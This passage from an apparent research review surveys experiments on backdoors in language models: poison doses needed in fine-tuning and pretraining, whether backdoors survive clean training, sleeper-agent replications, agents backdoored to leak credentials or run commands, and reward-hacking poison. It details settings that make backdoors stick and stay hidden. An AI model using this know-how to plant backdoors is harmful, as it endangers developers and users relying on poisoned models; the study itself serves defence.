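Clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors much more than clean pretraining did. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with dangerous requests when the prompt contained a trigger, with all the poisoned examples at the start of the run. After 100,000 further clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

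A much smaller set of clean examples can weaken a backdoor if the examples oppose the planted behaviour. To counter the German-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues used questions in German with answers in English. They tested these on two GPT-3.5 models they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, one with 90 and the other with 180 triggered examples among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples cut the attack success rate sharply, and 100 or more brought it below 30%, though not to zero. In the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples cut the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 general instruction examples.

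These results are encouraging for developers, but they depend heavily on knowing what the backdoor does. The experimenters knew that it produced German and chose examples that taught the model to avoid German, though they did not need the trigger. This is realistic for compliance with dangerous requests, since developers already train models to refuse them. A developer who does not suspect that a model might leak its prompt, or run one particular command, has no reason to write examples against that behaviour.

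The backdoor in GPT-3.5 may also have been easy to remove. It came from fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changed only a small number of weights, which later fine-tuning could easily change again.

### Backdoors planted after pretraining

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on persistence, *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave after a trigger, then applied standard safety training. The backdoor survived, particularly in larger models. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it was planted entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The result therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a thoroughly learned backdoor, but not how few pretraining documents would produce one.

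Backdoor survival has also proved hard to reproduce. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, describes five backdoored Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Before further fine-tuning, all five gave the planted response to every triggered prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of them. Fine-tuning the models to answer like a pirate, a style unrelated to the backdoor, removed all or most of it from four.

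But the pirate training seems only to have suppressed the behaviour. When the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in clean training and returned later in that training. An attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten its backdoor. The corrective examples for Pythia may also have taught the model to avoid German without removing the link between German and the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the backdoor back.

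The replication gives no simple rule for what makes a backdoor durable. Durability depended on the model, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and how the experimenters had produced the training answers. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, longer training on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove. But the only model whose backdoor survived every removal attempt had 8 billion parameters and had trained on 37 million tokens of answers, while each of the others had trained on more than 100 million. In one comparison, tripling the learning rate of the clean training cut the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor to less than a tenth.

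Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor survives the kind of training that developers use for coding agents. They planted it by fine-tuning three existing models, so here too the poison came after pretraining. Before any clean training, all three models produced a harmful command on 100% of triggered test prompts. After 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 30-billion-parameter model.

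Reinforcement learning on software tasks then left the rate at 7%, 20% and 8%. There were 100 test prompts with one attempt each, so one percentage point is a single prompt, and this stage had essentially no effect. In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. A difference of six prompts could be chance, but there was no sign that the training removed the backdoor. This makes sense if the reward depends only on solving the task, because a model that never encounters the trigger in training never loses reward for how it responds to it.

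### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

Hu and colleagues were the first to show that a harmful action planted in a pretraining corpus can remain in an agent after later training. They pretrained three models with 0.1% poison, then trained each on clean data in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them on using a command line. The second was preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatic checking.

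They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a kind of ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is released. The table shows averages over three training runs. In every column except the last, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

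| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
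| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

#### What 32 attempts measure

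Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a released agent will meet the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. It makes the backdoor look much stronger than a count of single attempts does. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 73% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did. The successes were concentrated on that fifth of the prompts, where the model produced the command roughly one time in five. The 32-attempt figure is therefore closer to a measure of how many prompts are vulnerable at all. The risk to a user who encounters the trigger once is the single-attempt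 rate, which for the largest model was about one in two with ordinary text and one in 55 with the rare string.

Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary text, the final figures from the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model was more consistent, with a range of 87.9% to 96.7%.

#### How much the clean stages removed

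The success rates rise during supervised fine-tuning, probably because clean fine-tuning exposes the backdoor by teaching the model the conversation format in which the test presents the trigger. The rates after pretraining therefore can't serve as a baseline for measuring how much of the planted association fine-tuning erased. In the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, the success rate started at 100%, and supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the decline.

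Preference training and reinforcement learning changed little in Hu and colleagues' models, but both stages were small. Preference training ran for about 220 steps, compared with about 11,000 for supervised fine-tuning, and its peak learning rate was one-fortieth as high. Such light training was unlikely to remove a backdoor. Some commercial pipelines balance these stages differently. Zhan and colleagues cite the coding company Cursor, which built Composer 2 from another developer's model by continuing pretraining, then adding a short supervised phase and large-scale reinforcement learning. A backdoor might be more likely to survive there because the supervised phase is short, or less likely because the reinforcement learning that follows is much longer.

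#### The writing of the poison

Hu and colleagues also compared two styles of poisoned document, using the same triggers and the same 0.1% dose. With ordinary text as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 92.7% with one style and 3.2% with the other. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. A threshold, whether a number of documents or a percentage, therefore holds only for a particular kind of poison. When a study finds that a backdoor disappears in post-training, the result may apply only to the kind of poisoned document it used.

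### Lower doses

Hu and colleagues also reduced the number of poisoned documents for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. The final rate was 20.0% with roughly 500,000 documents (0.1% of the tokens), 0.8% with 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005% of the tokens). In single attempts, the rates were 3.96%, 0.04% and 0.07%. The last is about 22 commands in 32,000 attempts, and the same tasks without the trigger produced none, so the backdoor had left a trace even at 2,500 documents. Because the corpus stayed the same size, these runs can't separate the effect of count from that of fraction, and neither could Zhang and colleagues' runs.

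In one of the runs that scaled the corpus with the model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents and ended with a 20.8% success rate with the rare string. Three models of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%. The first model's success rate was therefore about five times their average, although its poisoned fraction was only a quarter as large. Either that run did well by chance or the additional 60 billion tokens of clean text substantially weakened the backdoor.

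This behaviour needs far more than 250 poisoned documents, but the experiments don't narrow the number down much. With ordinary text as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's final rate was zero at 250 documents and 92.7% at about 500,000. Hu and colleagues tested nothing in between at that model size, which leaves a 2,000-fold range for the threshold.

### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

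In Hu and colleagues' main runs, the final success rate rose with model size for both triggers. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Larger models may instead learn the association more thoroughly during pretraining and then lose it at about the same rate as small ones.

The results from Zhan and colleagues favour the second explanation, because their three models all began at 100% and differed only in how much of the backdoor they kept. The 30-billion-parameter model kept about as much as the 3-billion-parameter one, and the model in between kept the most. The comparison is limited because the largest model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and because all three backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

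Older evidence on model size is just as mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear effect of size on the other three behaviours, perhaps because none of the models had trained for long enough. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* notes that the original varied model size only for safety training by reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. The replication's results are weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, but other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

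If larger models do keep backdoors better, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor to survive until release could fall as models grow, even if the number needed to implant it by the end of pretraining stays the same. The models in these experiments are too small to show whether this happens at commercial scale. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 13-billion-parameter models. The largest model that either Zhang and colleagues or Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining and then turned into an assistant or agent had 7 billion parameters.

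## Fine-tuning experiments that vary poisoned and clean examples separately

Researchers have tested only a handful of poison doses in pretraining, because it takes so much compute. Fine-tuning takes far less, because it starts from a pretrained model and uses thousands of examples instead of billions of tokens. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters took about 25 minutes on four graphics processors. With runs this short, experimenters can vary the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently, repeat each combination with several seeds, and start every run from the same model. Model size then stays fixed as the clean data grow, unlike in the main pretraining comparison.

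### An early count from one dataset size

Researchers studied the effect of the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples well before anyone varied the number of clean ones. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They added poisoned examples meant to make the models judge any text containing a chosen phrase as positive, then tested the models on 13 classification tasks absent from the training data. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of roughly 5,000, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase. When all the poisoned examples had correct labels, the rate was 55.6% with 100 of them and 77.6% with 400.

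These experiments varied the number of poisoned examples from 20 to 400 but always used the same clean data, so they can't separate the effect of count from that of fraction.

### A hundredfold range of clean data

Souly and colleagues varied the numbers of both poisoned and clean examples. They reused the model from their persistence test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same backdoor, which makes the model comply with dangerous requests. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with the poisoned ones placed at random. They trained for one pass through the data and ran five experiments for each configuration.

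The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples along nearly the same curve at every dataset size, even with a hundred times as much clean data. The models still refused dangerous requests when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests but behaved normally on all prompts without a trigger and on 93% of those with a similar-looking wrong one.

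Ordinary capability tests would not have exposed this poisoned model, because it outscored a model fine-tuned on clean examples. On a benchmark of easy science questions, the original Llama scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and the model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples 50%. Part of the drop came from the format, since the fine-tuned models often failed to answer with the letter of the correct option.

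The amount of clean data also had little effect in the same experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the service, so the difference could come from the learning rate, the size of the model, or a training method that changes only a few parameters.

#### Language switching

Souly and colleagues got their most precise numbers from the German-switching backdoor, which they planted in GPT-3.5-turbo with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At every size, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If the attack required a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, the largest dataset would have needed 5,000 to 9,000 of them.

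These runs also allow a tighter limit on the exponent $\gamma$ in the power law $k \propto D^{\gamma}$, which the pretraining runs could only place below about 0.30. The threshold rose by a factor of at most 1.8 while the dataset grew a hundredfold, so

$$\gamma \le \frac{\ln (90/50)}{\ln 100} \approx 0.13$$

The limit is a little less firm than it looks, because most doses at the largest dataset size had only one run.

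Souly and colleagues also searched by computer for a simple formula relating the attack success rate to the number of poisoned examples $k$ and the dataset size $n$. For the Llama experiments, the search gave

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

As $k$ grows, $0.86^k$ shrinks towards zero, and the success rate approaches 86% for any dataset size. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and 34 for a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$.

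The formula is only a rough guide, though. The equivalent formula for language switching predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, but the experiments took 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions would fit about as well over this range.

### Refusals matched to the poison

In the compliance experiments, every dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals (dangerous requests without the trigger, which the model should decline). A dataset of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones therefore also had 50 refusals and 9,900 ordinary instructions.

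These refusals might make the backdoor easier to learn, because they give the model pairs of similar requests in which the trigger determines the response. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that clean examples of the same task and format can strengthen a backdoor. This would lower the threshold, but the comparison between dataset sizes would still be valid, because 50 poisoned examples came with 50 refusals at every size.

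A more serious problem is that exactly half of the dangerous requests in the training data were poisoned, however large the dataset was. The clean data that grew a hundredfold was ordinary instructions, which have little bearing on how to answer a dangerous request. A developer with a larger post-training dataset would probably have more refusals too. So the Llama runs are good evidence that unrelated clean data does not dilute a backdoor, but they don't test whether more refusals would.

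The language-switching runs come closer to testing this. Souly and colleagues describe no matched set for them, but every clean example was a question with an English answer, in the same format as the poisoned ones. The clean data therefore trained the model to answer in English when the trigger was absent, the opposite of the planted behaviour. Even when the clean data grew a hundredfold, the threshold stayed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

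Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, ran an independent sweep with matched refusals, using Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. For both models and at every dataset size, the attack success rate rose steeply until about 50 poisoned examples and then levelled off. GPT-3.5-turbo also began to agree to triggered requests at about 50 examples, but then stopped without giving any harmful content.

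They also removed every dangerous request from the training data, along with the refusals. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples to respond to the trigger reliably, three times as many as before, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time, down from about 80%. Removing the requests also changed the poisoned examples, so the increase can't be attributed to removing the refusals alone.

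### Learning rate, passes and position

The number of poisoned examples needed was much more sensitive to the learning rate than to the amount of clean data. OpenAI's service lets customers multiply its default learning rate. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues found that raising the multiplier from 1 to 16 reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

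Raising the learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed, but less than proportionally. If only the total distance that poisoned examples moved the parameters mattered, a learning rate 16 times as high should have cut the requirement from 90 examples to about 6. The smaller reduction fits the hypothesis from the Pythia experiments that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data.

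Wan and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect with the number of poisoned examples fixed at 100. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 29.9%, and stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced it to 21.4%. These changes also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 8% and 4.5%, respectively. A poison count is therefore hard to interpret without the number of passes, because ten passes through 100 poisoned examples expose the model to poison 1,000 times.

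Souly and colleagues also compared scattering poisoned examples through the data with placing them together at the start or the end, and scattering worked best. The number of gradient steps that include poisoned examples may again explain this. Twenty poisoned examples and their 20 refusals fit into two batches of 32 when placed together, but the poisoned examples can fall into as many as 20 batches when scattered.

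When poisoned examples were placed at the end of training, 100 or more worked very well, but 20 failed. Oddly, 20 were enough when placed at the start, even though a long stretch of clean training followed. Souly and colleagues also describe poisoning at the start as "mostly ineffective", so the surviving backdoor was probably only partial, and the 100,000 clean examples in their persistence test removed almost all of it.

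This is surprising because the last examples a model trains on usually influence it most. The only difference was the clean training that came before the poison. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when the dataset had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, so earlier clean training seems to make a fine-tuned model harder to poison. The Pythia checkpoints had trained on far more clean text but showed no such resistance. Souly and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation.

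When the learning rate fell steadily to a very small value, poisoned examples placed at the end of training had little effect, while those scattered throughout worked about as well as before.

The number of poisoned examples needed may not stay constant in much larger datasets, because the model could forget one poisoned example before it sees the next. In a shuffled dataset of 100,000 with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, an average of only 1,100 to 2,000 clean examples separates one poisoned example from the next. For 90 poisoned examples to be 100,000 apart, the dataset would need about 9 million examples. Forgetting could raise the threshold before the dataset reached that size, and these experiments would not have detected it.

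### Small adapters

Many people who fine-tune a model don't change all of its parameters. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze the original model and train a small correction to its parameter matrices. If $W$ is one such matrix, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + UV$$

where $U$ has only $r$ columns and $V$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000, which has 4 million entries, $U$ and $V$ at rank 16 have 64,000 between them. The corrections make a small file, called an adapter, that people can share and add to their own copy of the base model.

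Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether a LoRA adapter, a small correction to a model's weights, can hold a backdoor. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter member of Alibaba's Qwen family. The adapter was trained to label prompts as attacks or as harmless, and the backdoor made it label attacks as harmless when the trigger was present. The training data had 546 clean examples and up to 50 poisoned ones.

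The attack success rate stayed below 2% with 10 or fewer poisoned examples. It averaged 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23, and reached 100% with both 25 and 50. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% throughout.

Between 18 and 22 examples, results varied greatly from seed to seed. Lelle attributes this mainly to which examples were chosen for poisoning. But the seed also set the adapter's initial values and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

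Several other changes moved the threshold:

- **Rank.** With 25 poisoned examples, a rank-8 adapter reached only 53% success, while ranks 16 and 32 reached 100%.
- **Model size.** A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 58% with just 5 examples and close to the maximum by 15.
- **Model family.** On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 25 examples worked well in two runs out of three but gave only 30% in the other.
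- **Trigger.** With a different trigger, 25 examples gave an average of 79% on the smaller Qwen model.

Because the clean data stayed at 546 examples, these experiments don't test whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters. Lelle gives the reliable dose both as 23 examples and as 4.2% of the data. The results on model size agree with some of the evidence from Wan and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many texts as their 770-million-parameter model after training on the same 100 poisoned examples. But when they planted a backdoor that spoiled the model's output on any task, the largest model was the least affected.

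### Backdoors in agents

The simplest of these behaviours requires the model to change a one-word label. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a more complicated one in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent that runs commands on a user's computer. After the trigger, the agent was meant to carry out the requested task and also run an extra command that sent away the user's credentials.

Each of the 161 runs trained a rank-64 adapter for two passes over a mix of 25 to 3,181 poisoned and 795 to 3,181 clean examples, with four seeds for each combination near the threshold. The backdoor counted as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Even when mixed with only 795 clean examples, so that poison made up 49% of the data, 750 poisoned examples were around the bottom of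 the range in which the backdoor was installed.

To check whether the fraction might explain the results instead, Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by it.

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15 to 25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25 to 35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35 to 45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45 to 55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55 to 65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65 to 100% | 4 of 4 |

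They conclude that there is no steady trend, because the success rate falls between the 25–35% group and the 35–45% group. That conclusion is too strong, since the drop is small enough to be chance and the rate otherwise climbs from zero to 100%. The climb is unsurprising, because runs with a higher poisoned share also tended to have more poisoned examples.

Comparing runs with the same fraction of poisoned examples gives a better argument. At 30% poison, a dataset with 795 clean examples has about 340 poisoned ones, and a dataset with 3,181 clean examples has about 1,360. The backdoor never installed with 340 poisoned examples but often did with 1,360, so the fraction alone can't determine whether it installs.

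The evidence is still weaker than that of Souly and colleagues, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Each run also made two passes over its data, so runs with fewer clean examples trained for fewer gradient steps. Some of the failures at high poisoned fractions may therefore reflect shorter training.

#### Chance near the threshold

In one combination, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, the four seeds gave success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007. Someone fine-tuning on this data could not tell from the loss whether the model had learned the backdoor.

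The same four runs show that 1,000 poisoned examples are not reliably enough, since even 2,000 failed badly in one of the four. Pallakonda and colleagues don't estimate the probability of success for each combination, because four runs are too few. If two of the four succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 93%.

#### Leaks without the trigger

Clean data had little effect on whether the model learned the backdoor but a large effect on whether the backdoor stayed hidden. The table covers the 63 runs in which the model learned the backdoor and counts a backdoor as hidden if it fired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

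| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor | Hidden | Median firing rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Pallakonda and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Backdoors stayed hidden in 31 of the 36 runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, and in 7 of the 27 where they did. The number of clean examples separates the runs even better. Backdoors stayed hidden in 34 of the 35 runs with at least 1,988 clean examples, and in 4 of the 28 with fewer. Perhaps the model needs a certain number of clean examples to learn when not to run the command, just as it needs a certain number of poisoned ones to learn to run it. The ratio and the number of clean examples vary together too closely in these runs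 to tell the two explanations apart.

Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3.5-turbo. When they held the number of poisoned examples fixed and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the rate of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger fell from about 15% to almost zero. Extra clean data can help an attacker because a model that misbehaves on ordinary prompts is much easier to catch.

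#### Two other agents

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, fine-tuned agents to leak user data after a trigger. Agents that used software tools were trained on about 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples produced no leaks, 80 produced leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 produced them in 97%. Agents that browsed websites were trained on 45,000 clean examples. Their leaks first appeared with 225 poisoned examples and reached 99% of tasks with 454.

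The web agent needed more poisoned examples than the tool-using agent, but they made up a smaller share of its data. This result seems to fall between a constant count and a constant fraction. However, the two agents did different tasks with different triggers, and Boisvert and colleagues did not vary the clean data for either.

In their other tests, attack success varied widely with model size and trigger type. In the tool-using setting, 200 poisoned examples gave 47% success on a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the web setting, with 5% of the data poisoned, one type of trigger gave 98% success and another gave 8%.

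### How widely the thresholds differ

The table puts the main results in order of the number of poisoned examples needed.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Training | Clean examples | Poisoned examples needed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label attacks as harmless | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Adapter | 546 | 15 or fewer | Lelle |
| Label attacks as harmless | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Adapter, about 6 passes | 546 | 23 for over 90% success | Lelle |
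| Comply with dangerous requests | Llama 3, 1 and 8 billion | 1 pass | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 50 | Tan and colleagues |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI's service, 1 pass | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 for 80% | Souly and colleagues |
| Leak data while using tools | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | All parameters | 4,000 | 80 to 100 | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Judge texts positive | T5, 3 billion | 10 passes | about 5,000 | 100 for 93% | Wan and colleagues |
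| Leak data while browsing | 7 to 8 billion | All parameters | 45,000 | 225 for any effect, 454 for 99% | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Run an extra command | Qwen 3, 4 billion | Adapter, 2 passes | 795 to 3,181 | at least 750, often from 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |

The thresholds range from about 15 to 1,000 or more poisoned examples, a difference of over sixtyfold. In the best controlled experiment, a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data changed the threshold by less than a factor of two. The planted behaviour, the model and the training settings therefore matter far more than the amount of clean data, at least over the range tested so far.

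The behaviours at the top of the table do seem simpler than those at the bottom, but the ranking changes if we count training exposures instead of distinct examples. Lelle's model saw each of its 23 examples five or six times, or about 130 exposures in total. The 100 examples in T5 amount to 1,000 exposures, and the 1,000 in the credential-stealing agent to 2,000. The two backdoors in the table that were trained in a single pass needed the fewest exposures, about 50 for compliance and 50 to 90 for German. Accounting for differences in learning rate, rank and the definition of success would change the order again.

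Only the studies by Souly, Tan, Pallakonda and their colleagues varied the clean data, so only their results are evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the fraction.

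## Experiments in which the clean data or the fraction decides the outcome

In several experiments, adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples changes the poison's effect, so the poison count alone does not determine the outcome. Clean data weakens the poison in some of these experiments, as most people assumed before 2025, but in others the poison has almost no effect until clean data is added.

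### Poison that does nothing on its own

Clarke and colleagues built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on another model's outputs that have no visible connection to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A filter kept only lists of integers, so no German words got into the training data. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and asked them ordinary questions.

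Models fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the same lists were mixed with clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned models answered some prompts containing the name in German. The rate rose with the amount of clean data and reached 72% with 100,000 clean lists, when the poison was under 5% of the data. Prompts with other names, or with no name, got no German replies.

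The larger mixtures also trained for longer, which could have explained the rise. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4%. They did not repeat the control for the mixtures in between, but extra steps seem unlikely to explain the rise when the longest training had no effect on the poisoned lists alone.

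They also held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German replies was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and was zero again when every list was poisoned. A second, independent set of runs gave 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison. Both sets showed the rise and fall, but the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Even with 100,000 clean lists, the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned ones. With 400 poisoned lists, the model gave no German replies at the end of training. The share of German replies was 18% with 500, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500.

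That minimum seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 lists gave 0% in every run, although smaller batches mean more gradient steps. Larger batches worked in some runs, starting roughly when a batch held one poisoned list on average. At a batch size of 128, more clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned lists. Peak rates were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists there was no such decline, even with 400,000 clean ones. So this backdoor seems to depend mostly on the number of poisoned lists when there are many of them, and more on their fraction near the minimum.

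Some models can learn the poisoned behavior without any clean data if there is enough poison. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered in German every time. Clean data therefore changed the outcome only at intermediate poison counts, from a few thousand to about 50,000 for Gemma and from about 500 to more than 100,000 for Qwen.

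### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

The result might have been specific to subliminal learning, which is an unusual effect, so Clarke and colleagues also tried three other kinds of poison.

The first experiment built on an earlier finding that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to answer with bird names out of use since the 1800s makes it talk like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. Here, 600 such answers alone, all given to a user with a particular name, produced the 19th-century persona in at most 10% of replies to that user. Adding 20,000 clean answers, which gave other users bird names still in use, raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma. A Gemma control with the same number of examples and steps but only 100 poisoned answers reached 7.7%.

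These percentages are probably too high. A language model judged the replies, and when a person checked 220 that it had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Most of the rest had archaic fragments, which also appeared only for the poisoned user, so the contrast is real.

The second kind of poison was reward hacking, in which a model games the stated measure of success instead of doing the task well. Each poisoned example paired a reward-hacking answer with an instruction that asked for one. Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, so that a model ties the bad behaviour to the request instead of adopting it generally. Each training set had 970 examples. When all were poisoned, the model gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions with the instruction present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 20% were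 poisoned, the rate with the instruction was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

In the reward-hacking runs, 194 poisoned examples had more effect than 970. All the runs took the same number of steps, so training length can't explain the difference. The increase is modest, and each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints. Clarke and colleagues say that choosing the best checkpoint raises the rates a little.

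The last test used a small image classifier. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and labelled as 7. The training data always included correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Trained on this data, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

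When the classifier was trained on the poison without any clean data, it learned that low digits are 7s and mostly ignored the patch. It labeled 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7s.

### Only similar clean data has the full effect

The digit result suggests that the clean examples help by ruling out an explanation. If so, they should help only when they resemble the poisoned examples in everything except the trigger and the trait. Clarke and colleagues tested this by swapping in other kinds of clean data.

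| Poison | Poison alone | Closely matched clean data | Less similar clean data | General instruction data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German number lists | 0% | 33.6% (all lists) | 28.4% or 10.4% (half lists, half instructions) | 0% |
| Old bird names (Qwen) | at most 4.9% | 60.1% (modern names of the same birds) | about 40% (other current bird names) | at most 0.5% |
| Reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% (honest answers to similar tasks) | 6.0% to 8.8% (mathematics, science or coding sets) | 9.7% |

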